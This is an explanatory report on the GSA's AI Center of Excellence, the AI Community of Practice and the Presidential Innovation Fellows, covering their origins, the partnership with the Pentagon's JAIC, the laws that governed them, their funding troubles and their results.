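# Presidential Innovation Fellows and the GSA AI Center of Excellence before 2023

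## How GSA helped other agencies with technology

The General Services Administration (GSA) provides buildings, purchasing and technology services to other US federal agencies. Its Technology Transformation Services (TTS) employs software engineers, designers and other specialists who help those agencies build, buy and run digital systems. Between 2019 and 2022, TTS also tried to help them adopt artificial intelligence. It hired out teams of experts through its AI Center of Excellence, ran a network of federal employees called the AI Community of Practice, and placed technologists from industry inside agencies as Presidential Innovation Fellows.

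GSA set up TTS as a stand-alone service in May 2016. In June 2017, GSA moved it into the Federal Acquisition Service, according to a U.S. House hearing later that year. The government buys more than $50 billion of goods and services a year through this purchasing arm.

An agency that makes farm loans or checks the safety of toys might turn to another agency for technology help because it needs cloud engineers for only a year or two and may not know enough to judge what a contractor is offering. A central office can keep these engineers busy by moving them between agencies, and can apply lessons from one agency to the next. The shortage of people was worse in AI. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), noted that the government had no official count of its AI workforce and that reports pointed to a lack of experts.

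### Three forms of help

The Centers of Excellence program, which TTS began in 2017, places teams of experts in an agency to modernize its technology. The agency pays GSA for this help under a contract called a reimbursable agreement. GSA added an AI practice, the AI Center of Excellence, to the program in October 2019.

The AI Community of Practice, launched in November 2019, is a government-wide network where federal employees share AI use cases and lessons. It has no clients or projects. Through the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, GSA places technologists, usually from the private sector, in federal agencies for a year or more.

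| | AI Center of Excellence | AI Community of Practice | Presidential Innovation Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | GSA specialists and contractors, alongside the client's staff | Federal employees from many agencies; GSA organizes | A technologist, usually from the private sector, working with agency staff |
| Who pays | The client agency, under a reimbursable agreement | GSA runs the network; members take part on their own agencies' time | As a rule the host agency, which reimburses GSA |
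| How long it lasts | Months for an assessment, years if the client goes on to implementation | Open-ended | A year or more |
| What remains afterward | A plan, sometimes a new system, and client staff who helped to lead the work | Shared examples, guidance and contacts | Whatever the fellow built or changed, if the agency keeps it up |

According to *Five Years, Faster Federal Technology* (Rostami, 2022), by late 2022 agencies could get some advice from the Centers of Excellence free and without a signed agreement, and the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, paid for it.

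TTS expected the programs to support one another. Anil Cheriyan, its director in 2019, wanted to connect the people in government already using AI before sending teams to agencies. GovLoop's *GSA to Launch AI Community of Practice & Center of Excellence* reported that experts from the network might later work within an agency that wanted help.

Two other federal technology teams are easy to confuse with these programs. 18F was GSA's in-house software consultancy. The Obama administration launched it in March 2014 with a group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, and by its tenth anniversary it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and a few other public bodies, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. Its clients also paid for its work, but 18F usually worked on a particular product with its own designers and engineers. For example, it helped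 the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free system for filing tax returns online. By contrast, a Centers of Excellence engagement began with a broad look at how an agency ran its technology and left much of the labor to outside firms.

The US Digital Service was part of the Executive Office of the President, not GSA. The Executive Office created it in 2014 after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, and it sent small teams into agencies to fix important services, often ones already in trouble. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service.

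### The Centers of Excellence program

The White House Office of American Innovation designed the program, and GSA put it into practice from October 2017. It started with five practice areas, which GSA (2018) described as follows:

- Cloud adoption: analyzing an agency's applications, recommending which to move to the cloud, and managing the move.
- Infrastructure optimization: planning and carrying out improvements to computing infrastructure.
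- Customer experience: redesigning services around the people who use them.
- Service delivery analytics: supplying the expertise and tools to measure how well operations work.
- Contact centers: improving the way an agency handles inquiries, with current technology "including artificial intelligence".

The program used AI from early on to answer the public's questions, but AI was not yet a separate practice.

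The Department of Agriculture (USDA) went first, and its case shows how an engagement moves from assessment to implementation. In December 2017 GSA asked consulting firms for quotes on one-year contracts with two one-year options, as Nextgov reported in *GSA Taking Quotes for IT Modernization Centers of Excellence* (2017). It made five awards in March 2018, including infrastructure work to McKinsey and customer experience work to the consultancy ICF. In this first phase the teams assessed what USDA had and drew up a roadmap. That June GSA and USDA presented their plans to more than 200 business leaders, then scheduled a two-day session for companies to advise them on writing the next round of contracts.

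The second phase carried out the roadmap under new contracts. In October 2018, GSA chose Accenture Federal Services for a single USDA contact center and SAIC for data analytics, and approved ten firms to compete for cloud and infrastructure work (GSA, 2018). This was nearly a year after GSA first announced the program. A client that stopped after the assessment would have had a plan but no new system, so GSA's count of partners doesn't necessarily show how many agencies got new systems.

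USDA was also supposed to be able to continue the work without GSA. Federal Times (2017) reported that each center would draw on USDA employees for two to three years. GSA's *IT Modernization Centers of Excellence*, a page of the TTS staff handbook, explains that client staff co-lead the work so that it lasts beyond the engagement.

The next three clients were the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Office of Personnel Management and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. GSA listed them in September 2019, when it announced the fifth, the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The safety commission was still in its assessment phase at the time, but Cheriyan already expected it would need machine learning to sort through consumer complaints.

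By December 2022 the program had worked with more than 30 partners and had 23 projects under way. In an anniversary post, Rostami, its executive director, credited the new contact center, AskUSDA, with saving the Department of Agriculture $42.5 million, which was $18.7 million more than its goal. The post gives no calculation for the savings, so the figure is best read as GSA's claim rather than an audited result.

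### Why GSA added AI in 2019

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Two of its six objectives are to reduce barriers to the use of AI and to train workers, including federal employees, to take advantage of it. Most of the order concerns research, including funding, access to government data and computing power, and technical standards. It names GSA in one task, helping a committee of science officials report on how federally funded AI researchers could make better use of cloud computing. The order does not tell GSA to advise other agencies on AI, but it made AI a presidential priority, which gave GSA an obvious reason to offer AI help alongside the modernization services it sold.

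On September 9, 2019, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a Summit on Artificial Intelligence in Government, attended by 175 leaders from government, industry and universities. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the summit's key findings included that centers of excellence can be an important way for agencies to share what they know about AI, and that wider use of AI would need a skilled workforce.

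That endorsement is weak evidence that the model worked, because the White House had designed the Centers of Excellence and was now hosting the summit. GovLoop reported that Cheriyan used the same event to explain how the program would spread AI across government. TTS was by then in talks with the JAIC, so the summit approved a plan that was already under way. The Senate committee named another cause, describing GSA's move in October 2019 as a response to a bill introduced that May to create an AI center at the agency.

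### Who paid, and whether it was enough

TTS had to recover its costs from client agencies. It was funded through the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund that collects what the Federal Acquisition Service earns from its business lines. GSA could use the fund to pay salaries and overhead before a project brought in any fees, as long as it later repaid the fund from those fees.

A team also needed a signed agreement before it started work. Congress gives each agency money for its own purposes, so if GSA works for another agency without charge, it in effect adds to that agency's budget without Congress's consent. Federal News Network reported that 18F had at times begun work without signed agreements and so risked breaking the rule against this.

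In 2016 18F was on course to lose $15 million that fiscal year and expected to break even in 2019, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog warns on 18F's finances* (2016). Four months later the expected break-even date had moved to 2020. Nextgov's *18F finances in disarray, watchdog warns* (2016) quoted the GSA inspector general's finding that managers "repeatedly overestimated revenue" and had hired more people than revenue could support. In 2021 TTS leaders set aside the cost-recovery goal to focus on better delivery. By August 2022 the operating deficit exceeded $30 million, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s Tech Shops Face $30M Deficit After Priority Change Last Year* (2022).

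In late 2023, the inspector general listed TTS as a separate management challenge for the first time and wrote of a need "to restore confidence and trust" in it, according to Government Executive (2023). On October 8, 2025, the GSA Office of Inspector General reported in *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that after nearly nine years, TTS was forecast to miss its cost-recovery requirement again.

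That finding covers all of TTS, including larger operations such as Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. It does not separate out the Centers of Excellence or the fellows, so it doesn't show whether the AI work paid for itself. But the funding rule probably affected which agencies got help. A program funded by fees tends to serve agencies that can pay, and those are not always the agencies with the fewest experts.

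In *GSA’s Technology Transformation Services Violated Hiring Rules and Overpaid Incentives* (July 2025), the GSA Office of Inspector General also examined 32 TTS hiring actions that brought in 161 employees between April 2021 and March 2024. TTS used direct-hire authority for 21 of them. This authority lets an agency with a critical need or a severe shortage of applicants skip the usual scoring and ranking of candidates, along with the preference that veterans receive. The auditors objected that TTS used the authority but still ranked candidates to find the best ones. TTS also often had hundreds of applicants, which does not suggest a shortage. Veterans made up 9 percent of its staff, compared with 26 percent across GSA.

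The commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service rejected the auditors' method. He argued that limiting the number of applications was normal practice across government, and that the auditors were wrong to compare TTS's pay with that of another technology office whose staff did different work. The inspector general stood by the report. The auditors chose the cases by judgment, picking some because they looked irregular. They acknowledged that the results can't be projected to all TTS hiring, so the 21 of 32 is not an estimate of how often TTS used the shortcut. The audit covered TTS as a whole, not the AI teams specifically.

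More than half of the employees at GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS) held the highest grade on the general federal pay scale, and client fees were supposed to cover their salaries.

### TTS since 2025

In March 2025 GSA closed 18F. Thomas Shedd, the director of TTS, told staff in an email that the administration had identified the office as "non-critical" under a presidential order to shrink the workforce and a GSA drive against "non-essential consulting". The closure affected about 85 people, a GSA employee told Federal News Network. The inspector general has since added the closure to its list of inspections for fiscal year 2026, MeriTalk reported.

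The cuts went well beyond 18F. TTS had 688 employees on February 12, 2025. The GSA Office of Inspector General reported that by October, TTS staff had shrunk by 67 percent since late January, which would leave roughly 230 people. Shedd had said TTS would drop work that was neither critical nor required by statute. The fellows were not among the five programs he kept as priorities, but the Centers of Excellence were, perhaps because Congress had written that program into law in December 2020.

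TTS has continued to offer agencies help, but with a smaller staff and new leaders. In a May contracting document, GSA (2026) sought technical teams to support agencies with work such as running cloud platforms, security assessment and disaster recovery. In August Sam Corcos, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, also became acting director of TTS while keeping his Treasury post (Edwards, 2026, *Treasury's Sam Corcos Takes On 3 GSA Roles*). A GSA spokesperson said then that TTS would "continue to be an important part" of the administration's effort to make government more efficient. By November TTS's parent, the Federal Acquisition Service, had a new commissioner and was hiring again, aiming to add 1,000 people with an emphasis on entry-level staff (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*).

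## The AI Center of Excellence and its work for the Pentagon

In 2019 and 2020, federal officials used the name "AI center of excellence" for three things. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Defense Department's central AI office, used it for itself. GSA used it for the AI practice it added to its Centers of Excellence program in October 2019. Congress then gave the name to a GSA program it wrote into law in December 2020.

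The JAIC was calling itself an AI center of excellence before GSA had one. Its director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, described it that way to reporters on August 30, 2019, and said he expected funding to match, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon teams with GSA on AI Center of Excellence*. The JAIC had $93 million for fiscal 2019 and expected more than $200 million for 2020. It developed AI and worked on AI policy for a single department, whereas GSA offered a service that any agency could hire. When the JAIC became GSA's client that September, Nextgov took the deal as support for Shanahan's description, although the JAIC had only signed up for GSA's help.

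GSA's practice and the program in the law are harder to tell apart, because GSA counted the center it already had as the one Congress required. But clients paid for the practice's work. The law gave the program public duties, such as holding meetings and publishing information, that no single client would pay for. Even the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has treated the two as one. A table in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the center as established "in the fall of 2019 by the AI in Government Act of 2020", but Congress passed that law more than a year later.

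### Competing accounts of its origin

Anil Cheriyan, the director of TTS, announced the AI practice on October 8, 2019. Nextgov's *GSA Offers More Details on Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence* (2019) reported that it would build on GSA's work with the JAIC, and that Cheriyan said GSA could "reuse all that foundation" at civilian agencies. He discussed using AI to uncover tax and Social Security fraud and to improve loans to students and farmers. He was also meeting Department of Health and Human Services officials that day about a possible project.

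The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs credited the AI in Government Act instead, but it cited only the Nextgov article about Cheriyan's announcement, and that article doesn't mention the bill. Senator Brian Schatz had introduced the bill five months before the announcement, so the timing fits the committee's account but is weak evidence of why GSA created the center. In 2023, GSA officials gave GAO a third account, in which GSA created the center with the federal government's chief information officer and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management.

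GSA's account of the JAIC's role also has a timing problem. The deal was 13 days old when Cheriyan made his announcement, so there can't have been many lessons to reuse. When GSA announced the deal on September 25, it said it already had plans for an AI center. The JAIC probably didn't give GSA the idea, but it did give GSA a first client with money and an urgent need. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) called the deal "a partnership of convenience", which seems about right. The bill could still have been another reason for GSA to create the center.

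### What the JAIC wanted from GSA

Shanahan said the JAIC's other big challenge, besides hiring, was contracting. Its software teams wanted to build in short cycles and revise as they went, but defense purchasing was too slow for that. The JAIC was also planning the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform that would give military developers shared data, tools and software libraries for building and testing AI applications. According to Federal News Network, Shanahan said GSA had offered to help with "pretty much" every line of the JAIC's work.

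The two agencies began with a nine-month "discovery sprint", the assessment phase that opens every Centers of Excellence engagement. GSA sent senior specialists in fields such as cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity, machine learning and contracting, many of them with backgrounds in defense or intelligence. JAIC's *GSA Centers of Excellence to Support Development, Rollout of the JCF* sets out two lines of work:

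- **Joint Common Foundation strategy.** GSA would analyze the platform's design, look for gaps and help turn technical specifications into requirements that the JAIC had checked with users. It would also review the JAIC's plans for buying the platform's parts and recommend how to set up an AI development platform.
- **Acquisition modernization.** GSA would help the JAIC improve the way it took in requests and managed purchases, and would write a plan for changing its purchasing more broadly.

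Calvert Smith, who led the platform work for GSA, planned to start by having his team interview the JAIC's project teams about what they needed and how satisfied they were with the current design. Starting there was sensible because a shared platform is only useful if the people building applications choose to use it. In 2019 those applications included predictive maintenance for H-60 helicopters, disaster relief and cybersecurity.

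According to Federal Times (2019), GSA administrator Emily Murphy said the joint team would work on AI products for disaster response, humanitarian aid and predictive maintenance, and might later move into cyber operations, health care and logistics. This was more ambitious than the JAIC's list of what GSA would deliver, which contains reviews, recommendations and plans, but no AI products. The successes Murphy cited within GSA were useful but more modest than military AI. The agency had 28 bots, programs that automate repetitive office tasks, which she said had saved 50,000 hours of work and found 400,000 mislabeled products in a GSA purchasing catalog.

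By March 2020 the work had turned to data. Matt Rose, who led GSA's team at the JAIC, had said the previous October that agencies' limited use of data standards and cloud services could hold back new AI applications. GSA ran workshops in which JAIC staff worked out who should manage each kind of data, in areas from health care to predictive maintenance. GSA said these roles would shape a governance framework, a set of rules about who looks after data and who decides how people may use it. Shanahan said the partnership was "already paying dividends".

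### What the first year produced

In October 2020 the two agencies announced five achievements from the first year of the partnership: methods for buying AI, program management, environments for the Joint Common Foundation, data management, and help in creating a disaster-response group called the First Five Consortium. Because the list mixes finished work with work in progress, sorting the results into contracts, documents and working technology is more informative.

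The contracts are the most concrete part of this work. GSA reported more than $40 million in task orders within four months for the JAIC's Joint Warfighting project, which aimed to build AI tools for operational decision-makers. (A task order is a purchase under a contract whose general terms the government has already agreed.) The JAIC had expected a little over $200 million for all of fiscal 2020. It also hired a prime integrator, the lead company that brings together the work of others, which GSA did not name in its announcement. The announcement credits both the Centers of Excellence team and the Federal Systems Integration and Management Center, a GSA contracting office, without separating their contributions. It is therefore unclear how much of the speed came from the new AI center and how much from GSA's ordinary purchasing staff.

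GSA also helped the JAIC set up a board to decide award fees, the extra payments contractors earn for good performance. The board was meant to ensure that contractors used agile methods and prioritized AI tools and products. The board may have mattered more than the dollar total, because it gave the JAIC some influence over the contractors after it had signed the orders.

Most of the team's other results were documents, including an AI capability maturity model, a model of the AI workforce, and purchasing strategies for data preparation and AI testing. The team also supported a data governance framework and a catalog of the platform's data, and established procedures for managing data.

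There was much less working technology. One of the announcement's five headings refers to "enabled environments" for the Joint Common Foundation, but according to the text beneath it, the platform was still "working towards delivering" its development, testing and pre-production environments. The First Five Consortium, which was to give first responders AI tools for disasters, expected full capability in 2021. The announcement doesn't identify any AI application that military personnel were already using because of GSA's help.

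That is not quite a failure, since the JAIC had asked for advice on design and purchasing, and a year is a short time to build a defense platform. But readers can't judge the advice from the announcement either. In March GSA had said that faster decision-making would help measure the effectiveness of key AI activities, but the only measurements it gave in October were the value and speed of the task orders. It didn't report, for example, how long a JAIC purchase took before GSA arrived or whether developers preferred the revised platform. The praise came from GSA officials and their client, who both had reasons to present the partnership as a success.

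The purchasing lessons had not led to department-wide guidance by June 2023, when GAO found that the Defense Department still had none on acquiring AI, although many parts of the department were already buying, developing or using it. Some had written their own informal guides. GSA had described its purchasing strategies for the JAIC as internal guides, so nobody had promised that they would become department-wide policy, but a central AI office was the obvious place for such a policy to start. In 2022, less than two years after GSA's announcement, the Defense Department absorbed the JAIC into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

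### The AI capability maturity model

The maturity model is the clearest example of GSA bringing something from the JAIC to civilian agencies, as Cheriyan had promised. A maturity model describes how reliably an organization does a certain kind of work, on a scale from improvised efforts to methods that the organization measures and keeps improving. GSA's *How We Measure AI Readiness*, published on October 28, 2020, presented the AI version as a planning tool for organizations deciding where to invest.

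The model covers two kinds of maturity. GSA's *Organizational maturity areas* covers an agency's capacity to build AI into its work as a whole, and GSA's *Operational maturity areas* covers the functions inside an agency that affect whether it can put AI into practice. The model is meant to give senior leaders a top-down view of the organization, using five levels based on Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), an established system for rating how organizations manage their work. Program managers get a bottom-up view, which GSA developed from its client engagements, market research and case studies.

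At level 1 of CMMI, people improvise, and a good result depends on who does the work. By level 3, the organization has standard methods, which each project adapts to its needs. Suppose one analyst at an agency has built a model that predicts which benefit claims contain errors, and nobody else knows how to maintain it. Even if the model worked well, the agency would still be near level 1, because the work would stop if the analyst left. To reach level 3, the agency would need common ways of preparing data, testing models and handing them over to the staff who run them.

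According to GSA's *AI Capability Maturity*, the analysis should help an agency's leaders find investments that serve both quick adoption and longer-term goals. An agency with skilled programmers but poor data, for example, would have little reason to buy more modeling software first. GSA warned that the model was "not meant to normatively assess capabilities", so it is a mistake to read the levels as grades. A higher level means that an agency is better organized to use AI. It is little evidence that any particular system is accurate or worth its cost, and an agency could move up the scale largely by writing procedures.

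### Two laws with different terms

In December 2020 Congress passed two laws that covered GSA's AI work. The *Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act* (2020), Public Law 116-194, wrote the whole Centers of Excellence program into law until December 2027. Under the act, GSA may help agencies that ask in several focus areas, including AI, cloud computing and contact centers. Agencies must pay for the help, as they already did.

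GSA must also report on the program to a Senate and a House committee every year. The reports must describe each reimbursable agreement, including its schedule and deliverables, and give the total amount of the agreements. GSA's press releases about the JAIC lack these details, but the act does not require GSA to publish the reports. The first report was due in December 2021, more than a year after the JAIC's first year with GSA ended.

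The *AI in Government Act of 2020*, which became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a spending package, created the AI Center of Excellence as a program in its own right. The center was meant to help the government adopt AI and to make agencies more competent and consistent in using it. The law gave it seven duties, nearly all of them advising, consulting or sharing information. The law did not require agencies to pay, and its section on the center provided no money.

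The Senate committee had approved a stronger version, under which the center would have lasted ten years instead of five and GSA would have had to brief Congress every year on specific projects and on its recommendations to agencies. The enacted section requires no briefing or report. The committee noted a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Senate bill would cost around $2 million a year, mainly for four or five new employees and about $1 million to run a website.

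Congress also changed how the center would get its staff. The Senate version would have allowed GSA to lend the center's employees to other agencies, with or without payment. The enacted law instead required GSA to rely as far as practicable on people it already had and on staff borrowed from other agencies, again with or without payment. GSA could still appoint fellows from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and companies.

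This arrangement fitted badly with TTS's reliance on client fees, since it's hard to see which client would pay for a public meeting or for advice to the White House. Two million dollars a year would have been small next to the JAIC's task orders, but it would have paid for this kind of work.

### How GSA carried out its seven duties

In December 2023 GAO rated GSA's duty to create the center as "implemented". The rating required only that the center exist, and GSA had set it up in 2019. GAO confirmed several of the center's activities but did not rate the seven duties individually, and it left the Defense Department out of the review. The table compares the duties with what GAO and GSA have reported.

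| Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regularly bring together agencies, industry, laboratories, nonprofits and universities | GAO confirmed government-wide events and working groups |
| Collect and publish information on agencies' AI projects | GAO confirmed a monthly newsletter; agencies listed their own AI uses under a separate executive order |
| Advise agencies, OMB and the GSA administrator on buying and using AI | GSA published the *AI Guide for Government* in June 2022; it had advised the JAIC before the law passed |
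| Help agencies apply federal data policies to AI | GSA ran data workshops for the JAIC, also before the law passed |
| Consult agencies that run AI programs or set standards | GSA had worked with the JAIC; GAO confirmed working groups but did not name their members |
| Advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI | GAO gave no example |
| Advise the White House science office on AI research and investment | GAO gave no example |

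The center did best at bringing people together and sharing guidance, which overlapped with the AI Community of Practice. There is little evidence of its policy advice, though advice inside government often isn't made public. Any advice GSA gave OMB did not lead to a policy on time. The same law required OMB to issue guidance by September 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI. OMB had still not done so in November 2023, when it released a draft in response to a newer executive order. Agencies were supposed to base their own AI plans on this guidance, so they had to wait too.

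GSA also had trouble following some of the AI rules that its center was supposed to help other agencies follow. It was one of eight agencies with no plan to bring their AI systems into line with a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI. GSA officials told GAO they would write one after an expected new order and OMB guidance came out. GSA's inventory of its AI uses had gaps or errors and wrongly included research projects.

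The government was also slow to carry out the law's workforce provisions. Congress had given the Office of Personnel Management 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a job category for them, and estimate how many federal employees held such jobs. By September 2023 the office had listed the skills but had not finished the rest. Its officials argued that a single AI job category made little sense because AI work spans many occupations. That is a reasonable objection to a new category, but it doesn't explain why the office hadn't finished the estimate. The center was therefore trying to fill a shortage of AI experts that the government had not properly measured.

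The section of the law that created the center was due to expire on December 27, 2025. GAO still listed the center as a GSA responsibility that September, and Congress does not appear to have renewed the section since. Without a renewal, the law no longer requires GSA to carry out the seven duties, but GSA can still sell AI help to agencies until December 2027 under the Centers of Excellence act. The expiry date did not apply to OMB's duties under the same law. OMB issued guidance in March 2024, replaced it in April 2025 and must update it again by April 2027.

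## The AI Community of Practice

A community of practice is a group of people who do similar work and share what they learn from it. The one GSA created for AI could teach federal officials about AI and introduce them to people who could help. An official who wanted to use AI to sort grant applications, for example, might meet someone at another agency who had tried it and learn what went wrong. The community had no clients, charged no fees and had no authority over its members. It couldn't give an agency money, clean up its data or hire its staff.

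*5 essential elements for a successful artificial intelligence community of practice*, a post from the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, lists more benefits. Most of them, such as spreading good methods and connecting people across offices, fit this description. The post also lists help with recruiting and keeping talent, which is more doubtful because a network can make an isolated specialist's job more appealing but can't create a position or raise a salary.

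### The 2016 forerunner

Three years earlier, in October 2016, GSA had launched a similar community, AI for Citizen Services, for federal employees who wanted to use AI to serve the public. Nextgov's *GSA Organizing New Artificial Intelligence Group* reported that it would focus on services like Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. The Commerce Department had recently joined a hackathon at Amazon's headquarters, where one idea was for Alexa to answer weather questions with federal data. GSA (2016) planned for members to test new tools together and share ways of handling policy, security and privacy problems. The launch workshop was to bring together program managers from more than 50 agencies, according to *Sharing Public Service Visions for Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

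The community also ran a pilot in which agencies explored building their own AI assistants. Justin Herman, who led the work, said in GCN's *Infusing government with AI, one pilot at a time* (2018) that GSA had hoped for about six agencies and had to cap the pilot at 30. The main aim was to learn what agencies would need, so few of them had to finish a product, but the National Park Service released an assistant to the public. GSA also began negotiating terms of service for Alexa for the whole federal government, so that agencies would not each have to negotiate their own.

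The pilot's popularity led GSA to start a broader Emerging Citizen Technology program, which also covered blockchain and robotic process automation (software that automates routine office tasks). The program posted a collection of draft AI use cases online, including entries for 27 federal programs that had asked to join the pilot. GSA warned that the collection mixed early ideas and "moonshots" with programs in development, so it was of limited use to officials looking for tools that already worked.

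### The launch in November 2019

GSA announced the AI Community of Practice on November 5, 2019, four weeks after it announced the AI practice in its Centers of Excellence program. Cheriyan and Suzette Kent, the Federal Chief Information Officer, sponsored the community, and Steve Babitch, who headed the AI portfolio at TTS, led it. According to Babitch in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice*, the community had held its first event the week before, with discussions of chatbots, AI in grant making and a framework for judging whether a problem suited AI. He did not mention the 2016 community, although the new one covered many of the same topics.

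Any federal employee with a .gov or .mil email address could join the community. It used a very broad definition of AI that covered six kinds of technology: machine learning and deep learning, robotic process automation, human-computer interaction, natural language processing, rule-based automation, and robotics. A machine learning system finds patterns in data, whereas rule-based automation follows instructions that a person has written, such as sending every invoice over $10,000 to a supervisor. The breadth probably helped the community attract beginners, since many agencies already had simple automation. But it also meant that two agencies that both reported "using AI" might have had very little to teach each other.

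GSA's current page, *About the community*, and the community's annual report for fiscal year 2023, *AICoP FY23 Report*, both later gave 2020 as the founding year. This may mean fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019. The report also says that the community followed the AI in Government Act of 2020. That is wrong, because an archived copy of GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Community* shows that the community already had 959 members on December 18, 2020, nine days before the act became law.

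### Babitch's plans and the results by 2022

Babitch set out the community's plans on January 29, 2020, at a GSA event on AI in federal purchasing. He wanted to collect examples of AI in use, help agencies develop their workforces, and find and fill gaps in areas such as privacy, security and ethics. Federal Times reported that the community would hold webinars, workshops, training and quarterly sessions, and seek contacts in industry and universities.

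**Use cases.** Agencies had told GSA that they wanted to see what others were doing, and Babitch planned a searchable database. FedScoop's *Government developing AI use case repository for agencies facing challenges* described one example from the same event. Census Bureau analysts had coded construction projects by hand, according to the type of building work, until they built a machine learning model that was about 80 percent accurate. FedScoop concluded that staff only had to code the other 20 percent, but that would be true only if the model flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong so that a person could code them. Otherwise, staff would first have to find the errors. A useful database would need this kind of detail, and someone would have to collect it from busy agencies that had no obligation to provide it.

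The community presented use cases at its events, but the database is not among the achievements GSA listed in the 2023 annual report. By the end of 2022, the closest thing to it was a set of inventories that an executive order required agencies to compile.

**Workforce skills.** Babitch argued that AI projects were much harder to carry out when staff didn't understand the technology well enough. The community first responded with talks and discussions. A later version of its web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Community*, lists monthly meetings and event series on acquisition, privacy, inclusive AI and chatbots. The page points members to materials on MAX.gov, a site for government staff, so outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the teaching.

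The largest training effort came in September 2023, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI taught six sessions designed for the community. At least one session was attended by 4,842 federal employees. The community had only 2,895 members at the end of that month, so at least 1,900 attendees had not joined. In its annual report, GSA gave a satisfaction rating of 83 percent but no evidence of whether attendees did anything differently afterward.

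**Privacy, security and ethics.** The Federal AI Community of Practice's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Toolkit* (2022), written by its privacy working group, helps a team decide whom to involve in an AI project and what to ask about privacy at each stage, from identifying a problem and gathering data to testing, updating and deploying an algorithm. Asking early is sensible because a team that discovers a privacy problem just before deployment may have to throw away much of its work. But the working group stressed that the toolkit was neither guidance nor a checklist, so agencies could skip questions.

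GSA listed the toolkit among the working groups' publications for 2023, although the document is from January 2022. By fiscal 2023 the community had working groups on responsible AI, natural language processing and computer vision. The responsible AI group covered ethics, but no group was specifically about security. A steering committee of federal and university experts, formed in 2022, advised on the community's direction.

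Membership grew slowly in these years. The community had 1,219 members at the start of fiscal 2023, in October 2022, only 260 more than in December 2020. It gained 1,676 over the next year, 1,035 of them in the month of the Stanford sessions. These numbers are a better measure of interest than of influence, since joining took only an email. GSA warned members that the public could request any message on the mailing list under the Freedom of Information Act. This may have discouraged members from writing about failed projects, which are often the ones others most need to hear about.

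### The AI Guide for Government

According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources*, the AI Center of Excellence produced GSA's most substantial written advice. The community's role was to help people use such advice, and the guide refers readers to the community to compare experiences with colleagues at other agencies.

GSA's *AI Guide for Government* (2023), first published in 2022, is for senior officials who decide what to spend on AI, and it requires no technical knowledge. The first of its seven chapters explains basic terms. The next five cover the organization of AI work, responsible use, the workforce, data and technology, and the AI capability maturity model. The last covers choosing and running projects.

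The guide's most distinctive advice, in its second chapter, is that an agency should not keep its AI specialists in a central pool and lend them out on request. GSA called that arrangement "perhaps the most common pitfall". Suppose a benefits office borrows a data scientist for three months to build a model that finds incomplete claims. The data scientist leaves, the claim form changes, and the model starts making mistakes that nobody in the office can fix. Under GSA's approach, the data scientist would work for the head of the benefits office, in a team with software engineers and people who know how claims work, and that team would still be there to fix the model when the form changed.

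The agency would centralize the tools instead. A shared technical office would supply computing power, code libraries and help with security reviews, so that each team didn't have to buy and approve its own tools. Lawyers, purchasing staff and security officials would form a second team to answer questions such as who owns the data. GSA advised agencies to start with one project compelling enough to win over their leaders, even if the team had to improvise its equipment, and to combine equipment once several offices had projects.

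The Census Bureau example fits this advice well. Some of the analysts who built the coding model had taken the bureau's own data science training, which it set up because data scientists were hard to hire. So the people who understood the construction data could build the tool themselves.

The advice fits GSA's own work less well, because the Centers of Excellence also sent agencies specialists who eventually left. GSA could reply that its warning was about offices within one agency, and that its clients' staff helped lead the work. The guide also accepts outside experts in the early stages if they train government staff. But the worry about accountability applies to borrowed experts wherever they come from. A small agency with one data scientist, or none, can't put a specialist in every office, so it may have to borrow one anyway.

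A later version of GSA's *AI Guide for Government* gives three tests for choosing among possible projects: impact, effort and fit. The Census model does well on all three. Faster coding would let the bureau process more data and publish more from it. The effort was probably moderate, because staff had already assigned codes by hand that could serve as training examples. The work also belonged to a division with the skills to maintain it. GSA has since revised other parts of the guide, removing a section that described diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as essential to responsible AI.

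### The agency AI inventories

The December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI required agencies to list their uses of AI, which gave the government a way to get the information that Babitch had hoped agencies would volunteer. The Federal Data Strategy's *Community of Practice and Shared Solution Actions*, part of a 2021 government-wide plan, divided up the work:

- Each agency had to prepare an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, leaving out classified ones.
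- The councils of agency chief information officers and chief data officers, along with "other interagency bodies", had to coordinate the sharing of inventories among agencies within 60 days of their completion.
- Each agency had to publish its inventory within 120 days of completion, as far as privacy, security and other rules allowed.

The AI Community of Practice could have been one of the "other interagency bodies", but the plan did not name it or give it a task of its own. In its 2023 annual report, GSA cited the order as one of the policies that shaped the community's events. The community therefore seems to have had at most a supporting role in the inventories. It could help officials understand and discuss the entries, but the agencies had the legal duty to produce them.

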